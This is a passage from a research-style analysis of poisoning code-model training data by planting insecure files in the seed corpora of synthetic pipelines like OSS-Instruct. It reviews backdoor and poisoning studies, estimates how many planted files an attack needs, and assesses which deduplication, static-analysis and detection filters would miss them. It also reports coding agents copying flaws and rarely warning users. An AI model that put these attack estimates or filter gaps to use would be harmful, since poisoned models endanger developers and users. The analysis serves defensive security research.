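The teacher model would usually drop odd trigger strings but keep a name that it treats as the subject of the task, as it did with AxonbankApplication.

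Subtle mistakes, such as a missing length check, should also survive less often, because the teacher writes most of the solution itself and drops any mistake in a line it doesn't copy. Changing the programming language removes some flaws altogether. Ordinary Python code can't write past the end of a fixed block of memory as a C program can, but a query assembled from user input is dangerous in both languages.

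### How strongly insecure code in the prompt affects new code

The best-controlled evidence comes from coding agents working in a repository. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task several times and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

Sun and colleagues' first experiment had 96 tasks, made up of 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new application in a repository that contained up to five finished ones. It didn't need the finished applications for its task and wasn't told to read them. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, and also ran the tasks with no other applications present. An answer counted as a success only if it passed every functional test and resisted every prepared attack.

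Compared with an empty repository, insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three models. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the rate by an average of 4.4 points.

The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each pair, Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code where a known memory error had occurred and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version of the task and lacked it in the other. Averaged over five models, the success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower when the check was missing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

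The C and C++ result weakens the prediction about subtle slips, because a missing check is that kind of mistake. But those agents had to fit their code into an existing project, and imitating similar code is a sensible way to do that. An OSS-Instruct teacher has no existing project to match and is prompted to write a new problem and a correct solution, so its work is more like the web application experiment. However, the prompt draws the teacher's attention to the snippet, while the agents in that experiment could ignore the neighbouring applications.

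Gadey and colleagues tested snippets that an attacker had written. They studied systems that search a collection of code for examples similar to a user's request and add the best matches to the model's prompt. They planted 85 insecure Java and C functions, with comments falsely claiming the code was safe, among 12,053 entries of repaired code. Each function matched one programming request that the attacker expected users to make.

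The planted function was among the three examples that reached the prompt for all 85 requests. The generated code contained the attacker's chosen weakness in 79 cases with Code Llama 13B, and in 68 cases each with Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B.

The false comments made little difference. Without them, Code Llama still produced the weakness in 77 cases, compared with 25 when secure functions replaced the planted ones. Insecure code alone therefore accounts for most of the effect. This matters for seeds because a random cut often separates a comment from the code it describes.

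The flaws may not explain the whole gap between 25 and 77. Gadey and colleagues scored how closely Qwen's output resembled each version of the functions, and got 0.594 for the planted functions and 0.169 for the secure originals. The scores should have been close if the two versions differed by only a line or two, so the versions probably differed in other ways as well.

The verdicts also depend on another language model, which judged whether each output was vulnerable. The main judge found the weakness in 68 of Qwen's 85 outputs, while a second judge found it in all 85.

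This setting is much more favourable to an attacker than OSS-Instruct. The user asks for almost exactly what the planted function does, and the model receives the whole function as an example to follow, whereas an OSS-Instruct teacher receives only a fragment and generates a different task. The generators were also fairly small (9 to 16 billion parameters), though many developers have used teachers that are no more capable.

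### Whether the flaw fits the new task

An insecure example has little effect if the new program has no place for the same mistake. Sun and colleagues repeated the web application experiment with neighbours whose types of weakness did not apply to the new task. The changes in security were small and inconsistent, even when the prompt told the agent to follow the existing style.

With OSS-Instruct, the flaw often fits the task because the teacher derives the task from the snippet. A seed that queries a database will probably lead to a task about databases, where the solution could build a query in the same unsafe way. The attacker doesn't have to guess what a user will ask for, as in the study by Gadey and colleagues. But the teacher can also change the subject so much that the flaw no longer applies. A snippet that loads a saved model with an unsafe function could become an exercise about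 training a model, with no file to load.

Gadey and colleagues also ran 50 requests for which they had not written a planted function. A planted function reached the prompt in eight cases, and the output contained the target weakness in six of them. That suggests a flaw can pass into a task it wasn't written for. However, they chose the requests to cover the same types of weakness, so some of the six outputs would probably have been insecure anyway. They didn't run the eight requests again without the planted code.

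Two projects deliberately turn vulnerable code into programming tasks, to train models to write safer code. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used a method modelled on OSS-Instruct. They gave a model code confirmed to be vulnerable and a description of the flaw, and asked it for requests that would lead another model to write code with a similar flaw. Some requests describe only what the program should do, such as running a shell command. Others name the dangerous function to use. These requests, together with tasks that ask a model to continue or edit existing code, total 69,000 prompts.

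The two kinds of request correspond to two ways a planted snippet could affect an OSS-Instruct task. The teacher might keep only the situation from the snippet, in which case the solution's security depends on how the teacher usually writes code. Or it might write the insecure choice into the problem, so that only an insecure solution is correct.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, put more distance between the code and the task. Their pipeline has two steps:

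1. A model reads a vulnerable snippet and its type of weakness, and suggests several kinds of software project in which such code could plausibly occur.
2. Given one of these projects, the type of weakness and a randomly chosen programming language, a model writes a task that is likely to produce the weakness.

This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness in five languages. The second step doesn't include the snippet, so information about the flaw reaches the task mainly through the label for the type of weakness. Without that label, the task would keep the general setting but lose most of what made the original code dangerous.

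Both projects tell the model which flaw to aim for, whereas OSS-Instruct doesn't. They show that a model can use vulnerable code to write tasks that invite mistakes, but not that an ordinary teacher model would write such tasks without being told to.

### Whether the teacher repairs the flaw

A capable teacher may write security flaws that it can recognise. Sun and colleagues asked each of three agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code it had written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

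The five models rarely volunteered a warning about their vulnerable programs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, raising the problem in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and three of the models never did. An OSS-Instruct teacher has even less opportunity to warn, because it writes the problem and solution in a single response and nobody asks it to review them.

The wording of the prompt changes how much agents copy. Sun and colleagues tried three additions in the C and C++ experiment:

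| Addition to the prompt | Gap in success rate between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the repository's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, or follow good security practice (tested separately) | 11 to 32 points |

When reminded about good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time if the surrounding code was secure but only 68% of the time if it was insecure. In the web application experiment, the warning about bugs also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, which suggests that it made the agents rely less on existing code, whether secure or not.

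The OSS-Instruct prompt has no such reminder, and its request to take inspiration from the snippet is closer to the instruction to follow the existing style. Developers could easily add a sentence about security, which would probably reduce copying but not stop it.

Gadey and colleagues found the same with a stronger intervention, a defence called CodeGuarder that adds advice about the relevant weaknesses to the prompt. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 40% for Qwen, from 93% to 71% for Code Llama and from 80% to 60% for DeepSeek-Coder.

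Models also fail in the opposite way, writing safe code when asked for insecure code. For *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 1,560 vulnerable programs, each time giving a description and an example of the weakness. Two static analysis tools confirmed the weakness in only 475 programs, or 30%. The true share is probably higher, because a program counted only if both tools gave the same result.

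Liu and colleagues got an even lower figure. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 19,284 snippets meant to break specific security rules, and their analysis tool confirmed 12.9% as vulnerable. They also had the model translate about 58,000 snippets from vulnerability datasets into Python, and the tool found vulnerabilities in only 3% of the translations. The 3% is a poor measure of how often flaws survive translation, because many of the datasets focus on languages such as C, where memory errors are common.

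These results give some support to the view that a teacher will revert to safe code, but the repair results from *Secure-Instruct* support the opposite view. For each of the 475 confirmed programs, the models made five attempts to fix the flaw, with a description of it in the prompt. Of these 2,375 attempts, 856 (36%) ended up in the final dataset. The team removed some successful repairs because they resembled its test problems, so the real success rate was higher. Even so, the models were given more help than an OSS-Instruct teacher, which receives neither a description of the flaw nor a request to fix it.

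### No direct test of a poisoned seed corpus

No published study appears to have planted insecure files in a seed corpus, generated tasks from it with a clean teacher, and measured the flaws in those tasks or in a student trained on them. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing this whole process, but they poisoned the model that writes the data instead of the code it reads. Sun and colleagues excluded deliberate planting from their study, though they expect it to exploit the same tendency to copy.

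The indirect results suggest a wide range for *t*. In the web application experiment, insecure code that the agents didn't need lowered the success rate by 3.4 points. In the experiment with Code Llama, planted functions that matched the request raised the share of outputs with the chosen weakness from 29% to 91%. OSS-Instruct probably falls in between, because the snippet shapes the task but doesn't match it exactly.

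If each complete three-line passage requires 4,800 planted Python files, as estimated earlier, one poisoned pair would require about 7,800 files if *t* is 61% and about 140,000 if it is 3.4%. Neither figure is a strict limit, since the two experiments used different models and measured different things, but the uncertainty about the teacher alone changes the number of files an attacker needs by a factor of 18.

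Researchers could narrow this range without planting anything, because ordinary public code already contains enough flaws. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a static analysis tool on 113,811 Python functions from GitHub, and it flagged 6,965, about 6%. The problems included weak cryptography, passwords written into the code and database queries open to injection. Some were false alarms, and they did not check the flagged functions by hand.

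A seed snippet is usually shorter than a function, so it would contain a flaw less often. But even if only 1% of Magicoder's 40,000 Python seeds contained one, that would be 400 snippets. Researchers could make a first estimate of *t* for careless code by checking how often the teacher repeated those flaws and how often the same flaws appear in solutions to similar tasks with clean seeds. The rate for planted code could be higher, because an attacker can choose flaws that teachers tend to copy.

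## How many poisoned examples a student model needs

Planted files can harm a student model only if enough poisoned pairs reach it. Several studies since 2025 suggest that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, in which case adding clean data gives little protection. Researchers have usually expressed the threshold as a share, which implies that larger datasets are safer because an attacker has to corrupt more examples to reach it.

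Experiments with a single dataset size can't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the dataset. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), Cotroneo and colleagues cited earlier work in which poisoning 1–3% of a dataset was enough. They poisoned 2.9% of their own dataset, and on average about a third of the generated code became unsafe. But the dataset was so small that 2.9% was only 20 examples, so the result is consistent with either explanation.

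The same problem affects the experiment closest to Magicoder's setting. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) poisoned the instruction-tuning data of three code models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2. They inserted malicious code into correct solutions, which still worked as intended. When the trigger was a phrase in the request, poisoning 0.5% of the data gave success rates of 76% to 86%, counting one attempt per prompt. When any request in a chosen category could trigger the payload, poisoning 1% of the data, or 162 examples, gave 75% to 86%. The dataset therefore had about 16,200 examples, of which 0.5% is about 81. To match the 0.5% result with Magicoder's 75,000 pairs, an attacker would need about 81 poisoned pairs if success depends on their number, or 375 if it depends on their share of the data.

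### A near-constant number

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed, to separate the two explanations. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

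The measure of success was perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

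Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could implant, so Souly and colleagues also tried making a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Their fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to a student model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted an equation to the results, in which *D* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

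*attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × D^(−0.86^b)*

As *b* grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. By this equation, increasing the dataset size *D* from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the *b* required for a given success rate by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so the weak dependence on *D* is more reliable than the equation's exact form.

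GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples, between 50 and 90, to switch to German on over 80% of triggered prompts, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Magicoder's dataset falls within that range of sizes. But the number needed depended strongly on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model. On the 1,000-example dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. The number therefore stays "near-constant" when a developer adds data and keeps the other settings the same.

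Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. This should help developers who, like NVIDIA, use seeded pairs in pretraining and then tune the model on other data. It would not help if the student trains on the seeded pairs last.

### Twenty examples in a code model

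*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller number for code summarisation, in which a model reads a function and describes it in a sentence. The trigger was an extra line that did not change what the function did. The payload was a fixed, misleading description, so the models had to learn one sentence rather than a way of writing insecure code.

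Wang and colleagues chose 20 poisoned examples because half of the repositories in their Java dataset contributed at least 20 functions, so an attacker might need only one repository. They kept the 20 examples fixed and increased the dataset's size. The table gives the attack success rates for the two largest sizes.

| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 examples | CodeT5+, 300,000 | CodeT5, 454,451 | CodeT5+, 454,451 |
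|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same line every time | 82.9% | 61.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| A template with varying words | 51.8% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| A different line each time, written by a model | Under 2% | 49% | 0% | 0.02% |

The main result in the paper's abstract is that 20 poisoned examples in the full dataset of 454,451, or 0.004%, implanted a backdoor, but this backdoor succeeded at most 14.1% of the time. The strong result is for 300,000 examples. A third model, PLBART, never produced the payload with 100,000 examples or more.

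These results support the idea that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters. At the same 0.01% rate, one poisoned example in 10,000 had no effect, whereas 20 in 200,000 worked with all three kinds of trigger. But the drop between 300,000 and 454,451 examples shows that the amount of clean data can matter too. Twenty poisoned examples is probably close to the minimum for these models, and near that minimum a small change in conditions can determine whether the backdoor forms.

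Batch size, the number of examples that a model processes before each update, is one such condition. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 1 by default, so each poisoned example caused its own update. In a batch of 32, the update also reflects up to 31 clean examples. With ten poisoned examples in 10,000, the average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. But a large batch is not a dependable defence, because Souly and colleagues' attack on Llama still worked with batches of 32.

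The number of passes over the data also matters. At a 0.05% rate, CodeT5 and PLBART showed almost no backdoor during the first three passes and learned it only later. Wei and colleagues trained Magicoder's student for two passes, so 20 examples might not have been enough for it.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, answered with bird names that are no longer in use. When they then asked unrelated questions in Michael's name, 8.1% of the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. After they added 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with current bird names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other names.

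Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. If every example has both the trigger and the odd behaviour, the training data doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on the trigger or on the task in general. Clean examples of the same task show that it depends on the trigger. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect.

A dataset built with OSS-Instruct contains many tasks in one format, so its clean tasks could provide this kind of contrast. But the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a matching experiment, Gemma-3-4b-it used the old-fashioned style in 77.3% of answers when trained on 600 poisoned examples and in 7.7% when trained on 100, with the same total amount of data.

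### A harder behaviour: running an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tests a behaviour closer to what an attacker would want. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that write terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They poisoned only the web text and used clean data in all three later stages of training.

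At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command within 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary string (a file path containing a particular company's name) and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. With a single try, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. Success rose with model size for both triggers. With the ordinary string, the smallest model produced the command within 32 tries for 13.1% of prompts, and the middle one for 51.9%.

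The gap between the triggers may have another cause. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a normal step. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and excluded downloads and installations, so the payload suited them much less. Insecure code may also be easier to elicit when it fits the request.

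A 0.1% rate sounds small, but it meant about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, using one training run for each:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Prompts that produced the command within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The backdoor still had some effect at 0.0005%, since the same tasks never produced the command without the trigger. But the figure was higher at the lower rate, which shows how noisy single runs are. Five further runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, had a success rate of zero.

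The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every behaviour. Running a specific command is harder to learn than writing gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured it after much more training. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

The form of the poison also made a large difference. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note that a certain path calls for the command. With the ordinary string, these documents reached 92.7%, while sample conversations in which an assistant follows the rule reached 3.2%. OSS-Instruct pairs resemble the sample conversations because they contain a request and an answer. This is reassuring for developers who use such pairs in pretraining and train on clean data afterwards, but it provides little evidence about a student whose last training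 stage contains the poison.

### From poisoned pairs to planted files

In the earlier calculation for Magicoder's Python seeds, a planted file had a 1 in 322 chance of becoming a seed, and a 100-line file had about a 1 in 4,800 chance of supplying a complete 3-line passage. To reach the thresholds above, an attacker would have to get 322 files into the corpus for each poisoned pair, or about 4,800 if the pair requires the complete passage.

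| Source of the threshold | Poisoned pairs | Planted files if any part of the file will do | Planted files if a complete 3-line passage must be drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, code summarisation | 20 | 6,400 | 95,000 |
| Hossen and colleagues, triggered backdoor, same number | 81 | 26,000 | 390,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, upper end | 90 | 29,000 | 430,000 |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish in pretraining | 250 | 80,000 | 1.2 million |
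| Hossen and colleagues, triggered backdoor, same share (0.5%) | 375 | 121,000 | 1.8 million |
| Hu and colleagues, lowest rate with any success | 2,500 | 800,000 | 12 million |

The 0.2% rate that Aghakhani and colleagues used for TrojanPuzzle would fall between the third and fourth rows, at about 150 pairs.

The corpus had 12.9 million Python files, so 6,400 planted files would equal 0.05% of that number and 1.2 million about 9%. Planting 12 million would nearly double the corpus and lower each file's chance of selection, so the attacker would still get too few poisoned examples selected.

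The table gives averages, so an attacker who planted 6,400 files would have only about an even chance of getting 20 or more seeds. The attacker would need about 9,000 files for a 95% chance.

If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, an attacker needs to plant fewer files when the developer draws more seeds. With 400,000 Python seeds from the same corpus instead of 40,000, the figures for 20 pairs would fall to about 640 and 9,500 files. SelfCodeAlign's design is even more exposed, because 67 accepted functions would produce about 20 pairs, though its concept step would remove many payloads.

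### Why an attacker would need more files than this

The table understates how many files an attacker would need because it is calculated for a teacher that passes on every payload. At the survival rates considered earlier, the 95,000 files for 20 complete passages would become about 156,000 (at 61%) or 2.8 million (at 3.4%).

Those percentages cover only the payload, but a backdoor also needs its trigger. In the studies behind the table, the researchers wrote the poisoned examples themselves and kept trigger and payload together. A teacher model may drop either one from the examples it generates. A pair that keeps the trigger but has a secure solution works against the backdoor, because the student then trains on an example of the trigger with normal behaviour.

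Even when both survive, they will vary. Wang and colleagues found that varied triggers generally worked less well than fixed ones. For CodeT5 with 300,000 examples, the attack success rate fell from 82.9% when the trigger was an identical line to under 2% when the line was different each time. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their documents but kept the link between trigger and command the same. An attacker who plants seeds can vary the files but can't ensure that the teacher's output preserves that link.

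### A general drift towards insecure code

The thresholds for backdoors may not apply to an insecure habit with no trigger. Clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the insecure code. But if the attacker wants all password code to be weak, every clean example of password code trains the student against the habit. The outcome probably depends on the share of bad examples among similar tasks.

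The share of poisoned examples within one kind of task can be large even if the overall poisoning rate is small. Suppose 750 of Magicoder's 75,000 tasks involved storing passwords. Twenty insecure solutions would be 2.7% of them, and 250 would be a third. In the category attack by Hossen and colleagues, all 162 poisoned examples similarly answered the same kind of request.

There is some evidence that general damage follows the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text of small language models and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality approximately followed a power law:

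*relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a*

Here *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training time. Under this law, the damage shrinks steadily as clean data dilutes the poison, and there is no fixed number of poisoned examples at which it appears. However, Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than most attack studies, and perplexity doesn't measure whether code is secure.

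The results are less regular for fine-tuning on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, after training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. With a system prompt about coding, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the mixture was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was, so most of the effect was already present at 20%. The experiment measured the model's general behaviour, not the security of its code.

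Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested something closer to code quality. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 coding examples, with between 10% and 90% of them correct, and its coding improved gradually as the correct share rose. This is weak evidence that the share of bad examples matters rather than their number, because the total was fixed and so both changed together. The paper is also inconsistent about whether 10–25% incorrect data does serious damage.

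No study in this group tested insecure code at the rates an attacker could reach by planting files. Twenty planted flaws would hardly change the student's code overall if the seeds already contained about 400 accidental ones. The planted flaws could matter more if they all repeated one rare mistake in a kind of task with few clean examples to counteract it.

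## What screening removes and what the attack costs

The estimates of how many files an attacker needs include only files that reach the seed corpus. Developers run several checks before files get there, and some also check the generated tasks. Most of these checks are meant to respect copyright or improve data quality, so they stop crude planting much better than careful planting.

### Filters on the corpus

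Screening usually starts with a licence check, which does not stop attackers because they choose the licence for the files they publish. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that The Stack v2 also accepts files with no licence.

Removing duplicates has a much larger effect. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the files they collected were exact copies of others. Near-deduplication then looks for files that are almost the same. For StarCoder's training data, the source of Magicoder's seeds, Li and colleagues split each file into overlapping runs of five tokens and compared files by their Jaccard similarity:

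*similarity = number of runs in both files / number of distinct runs in either file*

Li and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.7. Two files with the same number of runs reach it when they share about 82% of them. Comparing every pair of files would take too long, so they used MinHash, which estimates the similarity from a short fingerprint of each file.

If an attacker publishes 1,000 slightly different versions of one Python file, this check will probably remove all but one. The chance that at least one version becomes a Magicoder seed then falls from 96% to 0.3%.

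Near-deduplication compares whole files, so it can miss a short passage that recurs in otherwise different ones. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026), a study of an educational subset of The Stack v2, found that many functions that differed only in names or values had survived near-deduplication.

The protection is also weaker if a developer removes duplicates by comparing whole repositories instead of files, as the makers of the DeepSeek-Coder models did. Huang and colleagues tried both methods on GitHub's Python code. Comparing repositories left 99 billion tokens, and comparing files would have removed another 68% of them, so the same planted file could survive in many repositories. The model trained on file-deduplicated data also scored higher, which gives developers a reason besides security to compare files.

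Quality filters remove little ordinary code. In StarCoder's data, these filters and the removal of benchmark problems eliminated only 95,600 of about 13 million Python files, or 0.7%. The filters target data files, machine-generated code and very long lines. Eighteen volunteers also inspected samples from 300 types of file, but only to check that they looked like normal code written by people. Huang and colleagues used more than 130 rules that favour self-contained, well-structured and conventionally formatted files, but an insecure function can have all these qualities.

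Some filters may remove part of a payload by accident. Lozhkov and colleagues discarded files with long encoded strings, which malware often uses to hide instructions. They also replaced IP addresses with placeholders to protect privacy, which could delete the address of an attacker's server.

Lozhkov and colleagues also scanned their data with the antivirus program ClamAV and removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. The corpus may have contained little malware, or the scanner may have missed most of it. Antivirus programs mainly recognise known malicious files, so they are poorly suited to finding a weak encryption setting. Li and colleagues mention no malware scan when describing how they cleaned StarCoder's data, though they may have run one.

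The share of planted files that survive cleaning, *s* in the formula for the attack chain, is therefore probably close to 1 for distinct files that look like normal code and close to 0 for mass copies.

### Checks on the code itself

Static analysis is the only common automated check that looks for insecure code directly. It works well on openly insecure calls, but attackers can disguise a payload to avoid detection. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, found that the analysis tool CodeQL failed to detect disguised payloads. Screening the files with a language model was also ineffective.

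Static analysis may work better on generated solutions than on public files, because the teacher may remove the disguise when it rewrites the code.

Type checks do less for security. An obsolete encryption mode is a valid value, so a program that uses it passes.

Functional tests have a similar limitation. They can miss attacks that use unusual inputs, and they can't detect problems that leave the result unchanged:

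- A program that encrypts a message in ECB mode can still decrypt it correctly.
- A login function that uses too few hashing rounds still accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one.
- Dead code, which has no effect on a program's results, doesn't change the outcome of any test.

A better test would also attack the program, as Sun and colleagues did in their experiments with coding agents. But somebody has to prepare suitable attacks for each type of task, which is a lot of work for a dataset with tens of thousands of tasks.

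Wei and colleagues tested whether Magicoder's incomplete solutions were worth keeping. When they removed about 7,000 samples with unfinished code, the student's HumanEval+ score fell from 55.5% to 54.9%, a difference of one problem out of 164. The result is better evidence that a developer can remove 9% of the data with almost no drop in score than that the noisy samples are useful.

### Known vulnerabilities that passed the filters

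Public corpora contain many flaws that programmers have already found and fixed elsewhere. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, a research archive of version histories from nearly all public repositories. They looked for files with a later update whose description mentioned a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

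Of the 87 million files in the cleaned and deduplicated subset, 19,944 (about 1 in 4,400) were found to contain known flaws, linked to 6,947 different CVEs. If Magicoder's seed corpus had the same share, about 18 of its 80,000 seeds would have come from such files, though the randomly cut snippets would often have missed the flaw.

The count is rough because it misses vulnerabilities that have no catalogue entry or that the programmer didn't mention, and it may include harmless files changed in the same update. Jahanshahi and Mockus did not test whether the vulnerable files made any model write worse code.

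Still, these should have been the easiest flaws to find, because they were publicly documented and had fixes. A newly planted flaw would not yet be documented or fixed, so checking for known vulnerabilities would miss it.

Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest that code nobody has modified since its creation is probably little used and of lower quality. Many planted files would be unmodified, but so are about 53% of the files in the cleaned subset. Filtering out unmodified files would discard more than half of that subset, and the link between unmodified code and low quality is an inference.

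### Detecting poison in a finished dataset

A developer can also look for poison after generating the tasks. In Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, the target is dead code that serves as a trigger. Their method, DEPA, removes one line of a program at a time and measures the perplexity of the task description and the remaining code. It gives each line a score:

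*score of line i = average perplexity of all versions that still contain line i*

DEPA gives a line a high score when removing it makes the rest of the program more predictable. It flags the line if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's average.

Tsai and colleagues tested DEPA on sets of programming problems with 5% of the samples poisoned. In poisoned programs, it located the inserted code with an accuracy of 0.85. It was much worse at telling poisoned programs from clean ones, with an F1 score of 0.28. F1 combines the share of poisoned samples that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The older methods scored between 0.09 and 0.14, and flagging every sample would have scored 0.095.

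False alarms would be a bigger problem at realistic poisoning rates. If DEPA found 80% of the poisoned samples, an F1 score of 0.28 would mean about 17% of its alarms were correct. With the same error rates, fewer than 1% would be correct at the 0.2% poisoning rate used for TrojanPuzzle. When Tsai and colleagues designed triggers to avoid detection, the F1 score fell to 0.19.

DEPA processed about 88 samples a minute on two consumer graphics cards, so checking Magicoder's 75,000 samples would take about 14 hours. But DEPA looks for dead code, which is a minor part of the threat to seeded data. A teacher that writes a new solution would probably drop dead code, but it could keep an insecure setting because the program uses it.

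Tracing works better, but only once somebody has noticed a bad output. Gao and colleagues' system, CodeTracer, starts from a reported prompt and the insecure code that the model produced:

1. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour without relying on variable names or formatting.
2. A smaller model compares the insecure code with the training files and selects the 500 most similar.
3. The language model checks which of these files contain the same unsafe behaviour.

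The main experiments used 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three types of weakness. After Gao and colleagues removed the files it flagged, the attack success rate was 3% or lower. Each investigation cost about $0.33 and took about 47 seconds. CodeTracer remained accurate with 8 million clean files.

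In one experiment, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. Losing 40 of 80,000 files hardly matters to a developer, but accusing the files' authors would be unfair. CodeTracer also relies on honest reports, so an attacker could submit a false one to get useful data removed. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review the reports.

If the planted snippets teach an insecure habit with no trigger, this kind of search would also find accidental examples of that habit. Finding them would help clean the dataset but wouldn't prove an attack.

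### The cost of planting

Writing the files is probably cheap. Assuming 1,000 tokens per file and a price of $10 per million tokens for a capable language model, the 95,000 Python files that an attacker might need for 20 complete passages would cost $950. If the teacher passed on only 3.4% of the payloads, the attacker would need 2.8 million files, which would cost $28,000. The files would also have to differ enough to survive near-deduplication.

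Publishing the files without attracting attention is harder. At 100 files per repository, 95,000 files would fill 950 repositories and 2.8 million would fill 28,000. Putting all the repositories under one account would be conspicuous, so the attacker would need many accounts that look genuine.

Deception on this scale already happens on GitHub. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns in activity from July 2019 to December 2024. He and colleagues looked for accounts that starred one repository and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories at about the same time. When they tested this method on a confirmed malware campaign, it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts.

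Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing malware. One repository supposedly held a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. At least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. These campaigns show that attackers can run many false accounts, but they targeted people rather than training data, so they aren't evidence that anyone has used such accounts to plant seeds.

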